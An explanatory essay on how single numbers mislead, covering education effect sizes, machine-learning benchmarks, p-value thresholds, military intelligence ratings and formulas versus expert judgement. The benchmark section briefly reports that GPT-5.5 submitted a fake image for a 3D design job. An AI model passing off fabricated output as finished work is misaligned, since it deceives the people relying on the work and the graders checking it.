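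No study described here has tested whether seeing the padlocks changes teachers' minds, but there is good evidence that the unit of the main figure affects how they judge a programme. Lortie-Forgues, Sio and Inglis (2021), in *How should educational effects be communicated to teachers?*, showed 250 teachers in England five descriptions of programmes to improve scores on the national maths test for 10- and 11-year-olds. The teachers did not know that every description expressed the same effect, 0.15. When it appeared as two months of additional progress, 71 percent rated the programme above the midpoint of a seven-point effectiveness scale, compared with only 20 percent when it appeared as a rise in the average score from 105.0 to 106.1 out of 120.

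The teachers also found months among the easiest descriptions to understand, even though months are the most likely to make a small gain look large. Lortie-Forgues and colleagues think test scores probably gave the most accurate impression, because English teachers know the test well. They suggest printing both figures, so that a teacher who reads "two months" also sees the 1.1 points.

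## Benchmark scores in machine learning research

Adrian Simpson's main objection to ranking teaching methods was that the studies behind the ranking used different tests, pupils and comparison groups. Machine learning researchers largely avoid this problem because they run competing methods on the same test. Some of them nevertheless accuse their own field of the McNamara fallacy by name.

### How a benchmark works

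A benchmark is a shared test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) describes its four parts: a problem to solve, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation data, a scoring rule, and a public leaderboard. In the MNIST benchmark, for example, a model learns from small images of handwritten digits and then names the digits in images it has not seen. Its score is the share it gets right. The best models now reach about 99.87 percent, or 13 mistakes in 10,000 images, and researchers regard the problem as solved.

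Benchmarks became the standard evidence because earlier claims were hard to check. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert assigned a group of students to build "a significant portion of a visual system" in one summer. They and others promised far more than they delivered, and DARPA, the US military research agency that paid for much of the work, could not tell whether anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s it switched to narrow problems with public training data, and judged every entry on data the entrants had not seen. DARPA had enough money and authority to make this the norm. Today researchers judge a new method largely by whether it beats the best previous score.

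### Recommender systems

The early statement of the charge concerns recommender systems, the programs that suggest films, songs or products. Jannach and Bauer (2020), in *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy*, describe how researchers usually test them. They take a table of ratings that users have already given, hide some of the ratings, and ask an algorithm to predict the hidden ones. A common score is the root mean squared error:

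RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − true rating)²)

A lower error does not always produce a better recommendation. Suppose a user would give one film five stars and another four, and each algorithm recommends the film with the higher predicted rating:

| | Prediction for the five-star film | Prediction for the four-star film | RMSE | Film recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.55 | Four-star |
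| Algorithm B | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.00 | Five-star |

Algorithm A is more accurate but recommends the worse film. Many researchers fix this by scoring the order of the list. But no score based on old data can measure what a recommendation changed. A shop gains little by recommending something the customer was about to buy anyway, and may lose the chance to sell something else. The right suggestion also depends on timing. A shopper who has just started looking for a camera may want to see alternatives, while one who has nearly decided may want a case.

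Other parties also have a stake in the recommendations. On a hotel booking site, the traveller wants a cheap room near the centre, the hotel chain wants to fill its emptiest hotels, and the site earns more from hotels that pay a higher commission. Predicting the traveller's ratings addresses only the traveller's interest.

Jannach and Bauer looked at 117 papers on recommender systems from two leading artificial intelligence conferences in 2018 and 2019. More than 92 percent relied entirely on stored data, so at most nine papers used another method, such as a study with users or a field experiment. At the specialist conference on recommender systems, almost three in four papers still relied entirely on stored data.

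Jannach and Bauer also cite several studies, including one from Netflix, in which results on stored data poorly predicted how well an algorithm worked in practice. They do not claim that the more accurate algorithms are useless, and YouTube has reported success with complex models. But companies usually leave out how large the improvement was and how the same algorithm scored on stored data, so outsiders cannot use the reports to check the benchmark.

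University researchers rarely have millions of customers to experiment on, which excuses some of this but does not justify reporting a slightly lower error as a better recommender. Most universities could also run a small study with volunteers, but only a handful of the 117 papers included one.

The field has changed less than the critics hoped. Beel, Jannach and colleagues (2024) wrote that new papers "often fall short" of evaluation practices researchers had recommended for years. In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, Said, Pera and Ekstrand revisited Xavier Amatriain's 2011 complaint about the field and argued that many of the failures persist in subtler forms. These judgements come from people campaigning for reform, including Jannach, and are weaker evidence than a new count of papers would be.

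### Multiple-choice questions and imaginary materials

Researchers in materials science use machine learning to predict the properties of new substances. In *Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine learning systems in materials science*, Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and Jablonka (2025) list Yankelovich's four steps and argue that many benchmarks follow them. Their version keeps the word "easily" in every step, which fits their remedy of measuring more and better. They open with a remark of Lord Kelvin's, "If you cannot measure, your knowledge is meager and unsatisfactory", which resembles the epigram that Fischer connected with the fallacy.

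Alampara and colleagues' first example is the multiple-choice question. Many benchmarks use only this format because a computer can mark it, but someone still has to decide how to count partly correct answers. Suppose two models answer ten questions, some with several correct options. Model X gets six completely right and marks half the options correctly on the other four. Model Y gets five completely right and marks three-quarters of the options correctly on the other five. If only perfect answers count, X wins by 60 percent to 50. With partial credit, Y wins by 87.5 percent to 80. Alampara and colleagues found this kind of reversal in ChemBench, their own chemistry benchmark, where the ranking of real models changed with the scoring rule and the weight given to harder questions.

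Other benchmarks omit something that matters more than what they score. Researchers often judge a model that proposes new materials by how accurately it predicts their properties, without asking whether anyone could make them. A model can therefore score well by proposing excellent materials that cannot exist. Researchers also focus more on data that is easy to produce. Calculated band gaps, which help determine how a material conducts electricity, are available for huge numbers of materials, but the usual calculations underestimate them, so a model that matches the calculated values closely has also learned their error.

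The choice of test cases can also make a model look better than it is. The ESOL data set covers compounds whose solubility varies by a factor of more than ten trillion. Over such a range, a model can achieve a high correlation and still fail to distinguish between the compounds a drug designer would be choosing from. The Army's test of the hamlet grades had the opposite problem because it left out the worst hamlets, which probably made agreement look weaker than it was.

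A large number of test cases may also provide little information if the cases are similar. Alampara and colleagues estimate that a benchmark of 100 nearly identical crystals, with a correlation of 0.99 between them, provides only about 14 independent tests. The usual formula for an average of *n* equally correlated results, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation), gives about one, so the problem may be worse than they suggest.

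They also criticize their own work. They built the first version of ChemBench from questions in university exams and other sores, then found that they could use it to compare models but could not easily tell which skills it measured. For their next benchmark, they started with specific hypotheses and wrote tasks to test them.

### What validity theory asks of a benchmark

Psychologists have dealt with this problem for much longer, because an intelligence test also produces a score that people use to draw conclusions about something else. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow their methods. On the account they adopt, validity belongs to the conclusion someone draws from a score, and the same benchmark can support one conclusion and not another. They write this as

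*M* and *A* → *I*

where *M* is the measured scores, *I* is the inference, and *A* is everything else that has to be true for the inference to follow. A researcher should state the inference exactly, list the assumptions, gather evidence for and against each one, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

The most modest inference from a benchmark score is that the model will do about as well on new cases of the same kind. This requires that the evaluation data didn't influence the model and that the cases are a large enough random sample from one population. With 1,000 questions, a score of 90 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 88 to 92, so a rival that scores 91 may be no better, although giving both models the same questions can narrow the uncertainty. Outsiders often can't check whether the best language models have already seen the questions because,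 as Alampara and colleagues point out, the companies that make them frequently don't disclose the training data.

Larger claims need more assumptions. To treat a higher score on ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into fixed categories, as progress in recognising images generally, researchers must also show that the gain carries over to other collections of images and that this sorting task is a fair measure of the wider ability. Claiming that a recommender system serves customers better because it predicts old ratings better assumes, among other things, that its recommendations lead people to things they would not have found anyway. Only an experiment with customers could test that assumption.

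Low scores can mislead too. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers tried to predict how young people's lives would turn out, and every model did badly. Some concluded that such outcomes may be fundamentally unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka reply that researchers must first rule out other explanations, such as too few families in the data or unrecorded causes. Skipping this check would come close to Yankelovich's fourth step, because it would treat the unrecorded causes as though they did not exist.

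This procedure sets no threshold for how much evidence is enough, so it leaves plenty to judgement. But readers can see the assumptions written out and dispute a particular one, which they can't do with a leaderboard position.

### An index compared with graded work

The research group Epoch AI publishes two kinds of evidence about the same models. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. In a separate test, it gives models tasks from its own staff's work and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees.

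In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models and four others on the graded work, and none of the six met the standard for employees.

Hong, Burnham and Bye explain the method in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026). They had used it a month earlier on the previous models. The tasks include designing graphics and planning research projects, and the score is the share of requirements that a model's work meets. Epoch would hand over a task only if the model met all of them, so, as in Cochrane's RoB 2, strength on one point can't make up for weakness on another. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them so little text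 that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, a mistake that would lead a human reviewer to send the work back however good the code was.

In the October round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 percent on the graded work and had similar scores on the index. Both measures showed that the models performed about equally, but only the graded work showed that Epoch could not yet hand these tasks over to either of them.

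The graded scores also need some caution. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had only 11 tasks, so if each counts equally, a single task can change a model's average by up to nine points. The percentage is also a composite score. Hong and colleagues warn that models may be earning their points on the easier requirements, so a score of 65 percent doesn't mean that a model is 65 percent of the way to doing the job.

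The index also hides differences between the benchmarks that go into it. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, split it up for the earlier pair:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole index | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra owed its lead partly to mathematics, where it scored a record 170. A company that wanted a model for programming and looked only at the overall index would have picked the one with the lower programming score. The lead was also small. Mantell and Stewart give Fable 5.1 a score of 166, so Epoch's figure for a single model can differ between publications by as much as the gap between the two models.

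### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks let funders check progress instead of taking researchers' word for it, and they let a student with a better method publicly beat a famous laboratory. The best example may be protein structure. Since 1994, teams have competed to predict the shapes of proteins in the CASP challenge, and in 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for models that had far outperformed earlier methods there. CASP has an advantage over recommender research because its organisers compare each prediction with a structure found by experiment, which is very nearly what biologists want to know. Jannach and Bauer make a similar concession about translation and image recognition, where they think higher accuracy generally means a better system.

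Even a benchmark with many mistakes can rank models fairly well. Epoch AI checked FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and corrected errors in 42 percent of them, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Scores rose, but the order of the models stayed broadly the same. The old scores were therefore still useful for choosing between models, though they understated how much mathematics the models could do. Such errors may be common. Of eight other benchmarks whose reviews Epoch announced in October 2026, it verified one, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

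Grading by hand is slow and has its own errors. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks take more work to assess than most standard benchmarks. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, expert graders agreed only 70 percent of the time about which piece of work was better, according to notes from the podcast Justified Posteriors. If they had to choose one of two, they would have agreed half the time by guessing, so kappa would be (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.4. Raters using Cochrane's original risk-of-bias tool in the review of asthma drugs reached about the same level.

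Grading with a model would be faster, but OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with the experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a 3D design job in which GPT-5.5 submitted a fake image. A grader has to open the project file and inspect the shapes to catch the fake, so a model that cannot operate the software reliably cannot be relied on to catch it.

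## Why numbers persuade: experiments and explanations

Many of the people in the earlier cases relied on a single number even though they could have looked at fuller information. These cases can't show whether the number itself swayed them, because it was usually also shorter than the fuller information or came from a higher authority. Experimenters can test this by keeping the information the same and changing only its form.

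### Choosing between a number and a picture

*Does counting change what counts* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants. In one of them, 1,000 people chose between a cheap hotel with a middling rating and an expensive one with a top rating. Half saw the prices as figures ($100 and $400 a night) and the ratings as rows of stars. The other half saw the ratings as figures (3.0 and 5.0) and the prices as rows of cash symbols. Everyone knew the range of prices and ratings, so they could work out what each symbol was worth. The share who chose the expensive hotel was 33.0 percent when the prices were in figures and 51.6 percent when the ratings were.

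Chang and colleagues call this "quantification fixation". They found it in a range of other choices:

| Option | Chosen when its stronger feature was a number | Chosen when its weaker feature was a number |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel with the better rating | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Intern with the better management grade | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Conference site with the better connections | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| Employee more likely to advance | 44.2% | 21.8% |
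| Worker with the better maths score | 66.5% | 54.5% |
| Charity with the better finance score (in person) | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| Charity with the better finance score (national sample) | 56.0% | 25.9% |

The format changed the result by 12 to 30 percentage points, so most people would probably have chosen the same option either way. The format still mattered when the alternative to a number was just as familiar. For the interns, one grade appeared as a letter and the other as a range, such as 93 to 97 percent. For the conference sites, participants had a key that translated every verbal rating into a score.

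In the experiment on promotions, only a mixture of words and numbers distorted the choice. Some of the 2,000 participants saw both features of each employee as numbers, and others saw both in words. These two groups made much the same choices, with 27.9 and 32.7 percent picking the employee more likely to advance. This gives some support to the reader of Idiolect who defended rough numbers against Yankelovich. If a manager has a figure for one feature and only a description of another, a rough figure for the second may restore the balance, provided it is roughly right.

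Most of these experiments had no right answer, because people may reasonably prefer a cheap hotel or a good one, but the hiring experiment did. Participants hired a real worker and earned five cents for each trivia question the worker got right. They knew how each candidate had scored in a maths game and in a game about angles, and the maths score was the better predictor of trivia performance. When only the angles score was given as a number, participants gave it too much weight and earned about 6 percent less.

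Chang and colleagues think people give numbers more weight because they are easier to compare than words or pictures. They tested this with two proposals for a park, one with more benefit to the community and the other more efficient. When the numerical feature was given as scores such as 75/100 and 25/100, 84.1 percent of participants chose the more beneficial park if that feature was benefit, and 75.0 percent if it was efficiency. Other participants saw the same proportions as awkward fractions, 51/68 and 23/92, and the corresponding figures were 72.7 and 78.4 percent. Chang and colleagues describe the effect as weaker with such fractions, but in this experiment it slightly reversed, so expressing a feature as a number isn't enough by itself to make people favor it.

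In the national sample of 602 American adults, scores on a numeracy test made no detectable difference to how prone people were to the effect, but those who said they felt comfortable with numbers were more prone to it. Chang and colleagues also considered whether people take a number as a sign that the feature matters. In a choice between restaurants, 72.4 percent called cost the more important feature when cost was given in figures, and 76.4 percent did when travel time was given in figures, so giving cost in figures had not made it seem more important.

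All 21 experiments come from one team, and none asked participants to judge a body of research. The most realistic experiment used an advertisement on Facebook and Instagram that asked people to vote on which charity should get $1,000. The team wanted 1,000 participants, but only 236 took part. The charity with the better finance score received 48.3 percent of the votes when that score was shown as a number and 35.6 percent when it was not (*p* = 0.065).

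A related series of three experiments with 3,193 participants suggests that numbers can also discourage thought. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2022), in *When and why people perform mindless math*, found that people are tempted to calculate when a problem contains numbers, even if the right answer requires no calculation. A familiar problem of this kind is how long three shirts take to dry on a line if one shirt takes an hour. When the problems had heavier numerical demands, participants did more needless arithmetic and got fewer answers right.

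### What a *p*-value measures

Researchers use the *p*-value more often than any other number to judge a result. It is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect and the study's other assumptions held.

Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times and gets 60 heads. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven, in either direction, in 5.7 percent of such runs, so the *p*-value is 0.057. With 61 heads it would be 0.035. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" if its *p*-value is below 0.05, so one more head makes the result significant.

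The *p*-value is not the probability that the coin is fair, which also depends on where the coin came from. A coin from a bank is almost certainly fair even after 61 heads, but a magician's coin may not be. The *p*-value also does not measure the size of an effect. In 10,000 tosses, 5,100 heads would give a *p*-value of about 0.047, although a coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time is barely biased.

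The 0.05 threshold is as arbitrary as Hattie's hinge point for teaching methods. *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) points out that the scale of *p*-values has no natural place to draw a line, and that dividing results into two kinds throws away most of the evidence in the *p*-value. Ronald Fisher treated the *p*-value as a graded measure of evidence, while Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson designed tests for choosing between two courses of action, which does need a dividing line. *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking* (2020) traces two common ways of reading *p*-values to these two traditions. Some researchers lose confidence gradually as the *p*-value rises, and others lose it all at once at 0.05. The sudden loss is called the cliff effect, a term that comes from a study of only 19 psychology researchers.

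### How researchers read results on either side of 0.05

In *Blinding Us to the Obvious*, McShane and Gal (2016) tested whether the threshold affects how trained researchers read plain data. They surveyed researchers in medicine, psychology, economics and other fields, including some who had published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

One question described a study in which terminal cancer patients did one of two writing exercises. Patients in group A lived for 8.2 months on average after diagnosis, and patients in group B for 7.5. Some researchers saw a *p*-value of 0.01 with these figures and others saw 0.27. The researchers only had to say which group of patients in the study had lived longer on average. The answer is group A whatever the *p*-value, because 8.2 is more than 7.5. Most researchers who saw 0.01 said so, but many who saw 0.27 answered that the groups did not differ,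 or that nobody could tell.

McShane and Gal also asked a question that did call for an inference. They described a trial in which 52 percent of patients recovered on drug A and 44 percent on drug B, with a *p*-value of either 0.025 or 0.175, and asked which drug would give a new patient the better chance. Drug A is the better bet in both cases, though a less certain one in the second, but researchers were much less likely to say so when the *p*-value was above 0.05. The threshold mattered less when researchers were asked which drug they would choose, especially for themselves or someone close to them. Many of them therefore seem to have understood which way the evidence pointed, but followed a convention when asked to describe it.

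Researchers learn not to announce differences that may be due to chance, which could justify the cautious answers to the second question. It doesn't justify the answers to the first question, which required no inference beyond the patients in the study. *Abandon Statistical Significance* (2017), which McShane and Gal wrote with others, reports that a follow-up found the same errors among statisticians. The follow-up extends the result to the people best trained to avoid the mistake, but it is not an independent replication.

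Published papers contain the same error. ACTA (2026), an alliance of Australian clinical trial groups, cites a trial of simvastatin for patients with failing lungs. Patients on the drug spent an average of 12.6 days off the ventilator, compared with 11.5 on placebo, with a *p*-value of 0.21. The investigators concluded that the drug "did not improve clinical outcomes". But the figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.6 days worse to 2.8 days better, so the trial neither showed a benefit nor ruled one out. *Indeed the standard way that statistical hypothesis testing is taught* (2021) describes a similar case. In a trial of hydroxychloroquine after exposure to Covid-19, 11.8 percent of people on the drug and 14.3 percent on placebo fell ill. The confidence interval ran from 7.0 percentage points fewer illnesses to 2.2 more, and the investigators concluded that the drug "did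 not prevent illness".

### The cost of a threshold

Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and Blake McShane gave the clearest example of the harm in a 2019 article in *Nature*. Two studies had examined whether certain anti-inflammatory drugs are associated with atrial fibrillation, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm:

| | Risk ratio | 95 percent confidence interval | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier study | 1.2 | 1.09 to 1.33 | 0.0003 |
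| Later study | 1.2 | 0.97 to 1.48 | 0.091 |

Both studies found a risk 20 percent higher among people who took the drugs. The later researchers reported that the drugs were "not associated" with the condition and that their result contrasted with the earlier one, but they had found the same increase with less precision. Pooling the two studies in the usual way gives a risk ratio of 1.2 with an interval from about 1.10 to 1.31, slightly narrower than the earlier study's interval alone, so the later study added a little to the evidence for an association.

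Amrhein and colleagues also combined other researchers' published surveys of 791 articles from five journals. About half of the articles contained the mistake of treating a non-significant result as showing no effect.

*P*-values that look far apart may come from results that hardly differ. *Slamming the sham* (2019) makes this point about an experiment on electromagnetic fields and chick brains, whose researchers sorted the tested frequencies by *p*-value. If two equally precise results have one-sided *p*-values of 0.20 and 0.01, the first estimate is 0.84 standard errors above zero and the second is 2.33, a gap of 1.49. But the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large as that of either estimate, so the gap is only 1.49/√2, or 1.05, standard errors of the difference, and chance would often produce a gap that large. A reader who sorts the results into "effect" and "no effect"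 will nevertheless look for a reason why one frequency works and the other doesn't.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2019) defends thresholds, observing that if they were banned, the US Food and Drug Administration would have to give up its long-established way of reviewing the final trials of new drugs. Her main concern is that a procedure no result could fail doesn't test anything. A company that sets its threshold in advance can't decide afterwards that a disappointing result was good enough.

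This is a strong reason for a regulator to keep a threshold, because a regulator has to say yes or no and deals with companies that want a yes. Someone reviewing the evidence on anti-inflammatory drugs has no such decision to make, and loses nothing by reporting both risk ratios with their intervals. A label made for a decision misleads readers when it is presented as a description of the evidence.

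Warnings have had a limited effect on practice. In 2016 the American Statistical Association advised against basing scientific conclusions only on whether a *p*-value passes a threshold. Its statement had more than 3,600 citations by the time *The p-value statement, five years on* (Significance, 2021) judged that it had achieved "both a huge amount, and very little".

### A meaningless equation

Numbers may also impress people who can't use them. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 people online who had postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology, and rated the quality of the research. To one of the two abstracts, chosen at random, Eriksson had added a sentence with an equation and a mention of a mathematical model "to describe sequential effects". The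 sentence and equation came from an unrelated paper and made no sense in the abstract.

Participants tended to rate an abstract more highly when it contained the equation. Good Authority's *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2013) reports that people with degrees in mathematics and science were not more impressed by it. Eriksson attributes the effect to people's awe of mathematics when few in their field have mastered it.

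That explanation is plausible, but the difference between fields is weaker evidence than it looks. Dividing 200 people by subject leaves small groups, and finding an effect in one group but not in another does not show that the groups differ, for the same reason that the two studies of anti-inflammatory drugs did not conflict. The explanation also seems at odds with Chang and colleagues' finding that people at ease with numbers were more easily swayed, but both could be right. Chang's participants could use the numbers to compare options, which is easier for people who are comfortable with numbers. Eriksson's equation had no use except as a sign of expertise, and mathematicians would be the most likely to notice that.

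A similar finding failed to replicate, which is a reason for caution. In 2016 Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported that people were more likely to believe in a drug when a simple chart accompanied the text, even though the chart added no information. Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen repeated the experiment four times and found the text with the chart no more persuasive than the text alone, and sometimes less. Their result concerns charts and a general audience, so it doesn't refute Eriksson's, but it shows that making a claim look scientific does not reliably make it more persuasive.

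### Two ratings on one intelligence report

If a total hides too much, one remedy is to report its parts separately, as with security and development in the hamlet grades. A US Army study offers a test of how readers use separate ratings. Army intelligence officers rated each report's source from A to F for reliability and its information from 1 to 6 for "accuracy", meaning how likely it was to be true given everything else known. A report rated C2 came from a "fairly reliable" source and was "probably true". Under the manual, officers were to judge the two independently.

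In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) gave 37 Army captains 100 pairs of reports. In each pair, one report said that the enemy would attack camp X and the other that it would attack camp Y. One report had the better source rating and the other the better accuracy rating. The captains had to say which attack was more likely. They chose the attack in the report with the better accuracy rating in 72 percent of pairs, and in 78 percent when they repeated the task two weeks later.

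Samet also asked them to estimate the probability that a report was true. Moving from the best accuracy rating to the worst lowered their estimates by 61 percentage points on average, while moving from the best source to the worst lowered them by only 28.

These captains may still have taken the source into account. The manual defines the accuracy rating as an estimate of whether the report is true, which is what Samet asked them to judge. An officer who rates accuracy will normally have considered the source. In an earlier field exercise, 87 percent of rated reports had matching source and accuracy ratings, such as A1 or B2. Two-thirds of the captains said they could not truly judge the two independently. When two ratings overlap this much, printing both gives readers less extra information than it seems to.

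Later studies have only partly reproduced Samet's result. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility*, tested 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public with an updated version of the scales. When the two ratings clashed completely, the analysts thought a credible report from an unreliable source was more likely to be accurate than an implausible report from a reliable one. In milder clashes they showed no clear preference, and neither did the public in any of them. A 2023 study that Kelly and colleagues cite also found no difference in the weight given to the two ratings when people judged accuracy. When Kelly and colleagues asked how trustworthy the information was, both groups generally gave more weight to the source. Which rating people weigh more heavily therefore seems to depend on whether they are asked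 about accuracy or trustworthiness.

Samet's study gives a reason to want numbers, but no direct evidence that they work better than words, because both scales consisted of verbal categories with a code attached. Some captains said "fairly reliable" meant a probability of 40 percent and others said 80, and their answers for "possibly true" had the same range. Samet recommended replacing both scales with a single figure for the probability that a report is true. Two officers who read "70 percent" would at least start from the same estimate. But they couldn't tell whether the doubt came from a poor source or an unlikely story, which call for different checks. Samet also proposed keeping a separate record of each source's reliability, though mainly for the people who manage intelligence collection.

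### Numbers as protection for officials

Experiments on individuals can't fully explain why institutions adopt numbers, since an institution has time to choose its procedures. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials whom outsiders distrust turn to figures and fixed rules. He called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." An official who follows a formula can point to it instead of having to defend a personal judgement.

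Porter uses historical cases to argue that weak institutions rely most on strict quantification. Congress required the benefits of the US Army Corps of Engineers' projects, such as dams and harbours, to exceed their costs. When railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked its plans, the Corps responded with increasingly detailed rules for calculating costs and benefits. French state engineers in the nineteenth century also calculated, and were just as able to, but they belonged to a secure elite and kept more discretion. When a parliamentary committee pressed British actuaries in 1853 for uniform rules to judge insurance companies, the actuaries insisted that the work required their judgement.

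The comparison is persuasive because the French engineers had the skill to do what the Americans did but had less need to. But a few cases that also differ in country and period can't isolate the effect of distrust. The experiments here don't test it either. Numbers swayed participants in Chang and colleagues' experiments even though none of them had to answer to a superior, so distrust can't be the only reason numbers persuade.

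One set of experiments bears on whether a figure protects the person who gives it. Earlier research had suggested that forecasters keep more credibility if they give probabilities in numbers instead of words. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reproduced this effect when a forecaster had called an event improbable and it happened. When the event did not happen, words earned more credibility. The format made no difference for events that the forecaster had called probable. A number thus helped a forecaster who was wrong about an unlikely event, which is roughly the protection Porter describes, but it did not make forecasters more credible in general.

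### What a common scale leaves out

*Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens, examines commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts of one thing, such as money or points. Commensuration makes comparison easy because it discards whatever doesn't fit the scale. It also leads people to see the remaining differences in kind as differences in amount.

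Espeland studied a Yavapai community that refused to have its land priced. In the 1970s the US government planned the Orme Dam in Arizona, which would have flooded most of the community's Fort McDowell reservation. Planners could put a price on the land and compare it with the value of the water. The Yavapai said that the land was part of who they were and that no price was relevant. Even a very high price would not have met their objection, because any price would imply that enough water could outweigh the land. The government dropped the dam in 1981.

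Espeland and Stevens see benefits as well as harms in commensuration. A common scale can force officials to consider interests they would otherwise ignore, and outsiders can use it to challenge them. But they also describe a loss that the experiments were not designed to detect. Chang and colleagues took care that the stars and the figures conveyed the same information, so any change in choices had to come from the format. In practice, converting something into a number usually leaves part of it out. The promotion experiment suggests that putting every feature into numbers removes the bias towards the numerical one, but it doesn't show what would be lost by giving the Yavapai's attachment to their land a score.

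### Clarity and the end of inquiry

In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that because people have limited time, they use the feeling of having understood something as a signal to stop investigating. This usually works, because the feeling often accompanies real understanding. But a simple system can produce the feeling without the understanding, and then people stop too soon. Nguyen thinks numerical measures are especially likely to do this because they are easy to grasp, compare and pass on.

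The experiments support this explanation more than the other two. People who felt comfortable with numbers were more susceptible to quantification fixation, skill with numbers did not detectably reduce it, and presenting the numbers as awkward fractions removed their advantage. The explanation also fits Lawson and colleagues' participants, who calculated when they should have thought about the problem.

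But this support is indirect. Chang and colleagues admit that they could not separate how easy the numbers felt to compare from how easy they actually were. More importantly, their participants had all the information in front of them and only had to choose, so they had no chance to stop investigating too early. A direct test would give reviewers either a total score or a written assessment of the same trial, let them open the full report, and record how many did. If Nguyen is right, fewer reviewers with the score would open the report, and they would feel at least as sure of their verdict as those with the written assessment.

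## When a simple score does better than expert judgement

Reading the full report helps a reviewer only if the reviewer can combine its contents better than the score does. Psychologists have tested experts on this kind of task since the 1950s, mostly by asking them to make predictions about people. Given the same facts, a simple formula usually does at least as well as the experts. Someone who rejects a score merely because it is a number therefore risks reaching a worse verdict and committing Fischer's antinomian fallacy.

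### Clinicians against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared two ways of making predictions from the facts of a case. A clinician studies the facts and forms an opinion, while a formula combines them by a fixed rule. In one of the earliest comparisons, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave prisoners in Illinois one point for each of 21 favourable factors and used the total to predict who would succeed on parole. Prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the score at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided. Meehl found between 16 and 20 such studies, depending on which he counted. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the experts or more accurate.

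Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), counted 136 studies comparing formulas with clinicians. Formulas clearly did better in 64, clinicians clearly did better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. William Grove and four colleagues published the full meta-analysis in 2000. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and clinicians did substantially better in 6 to 16 percent.

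An average advantage of 10 percent is modest. The formula costs almost nothing to use, so a tie favours it in practice, though a clinician could fairly point to the number of ties. The clinicians had information that the formula lacked in most of their eight wins, but they fell further behind when they had interview material to consider.

### Equal weights

Many of these formulas used weights that a statistician had fitted to past cases. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that even this fitting was often unnecessary. At the University of Oregon, he took three facts about each psychology graduate student: a test score, undergraduate grades and how selective the student's previous college had been. He put them on a common scale and added them up with equal weights. The total correlated 0.48 with the ratings faculty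 gave the students some years later, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's ratings.

Dawes set this beside four other comparisons. The figures are correlations with the true outcome:

| Outcome | Judges (average) | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
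| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Equal weights can predict better than fitted ones because fitting also captures chance patterns in the sample. Dawes estimated that fitted weights become the better choice only when there are 15 or 20 cases for each predictor.

Some of these results are weaker than they look. The committee's correlation of 0.19 comes from only 23 students, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.56. It also leaves out the applicants the committee rejected, whom it had presumably rated lowest. The judges in the two studies of grades were graduate students, not experienced admissions officers. The first row is a fairer test of professionals. In that study, 5 of the 29 clinical psychologists beat the equal weights, but none beat the fitted ones.

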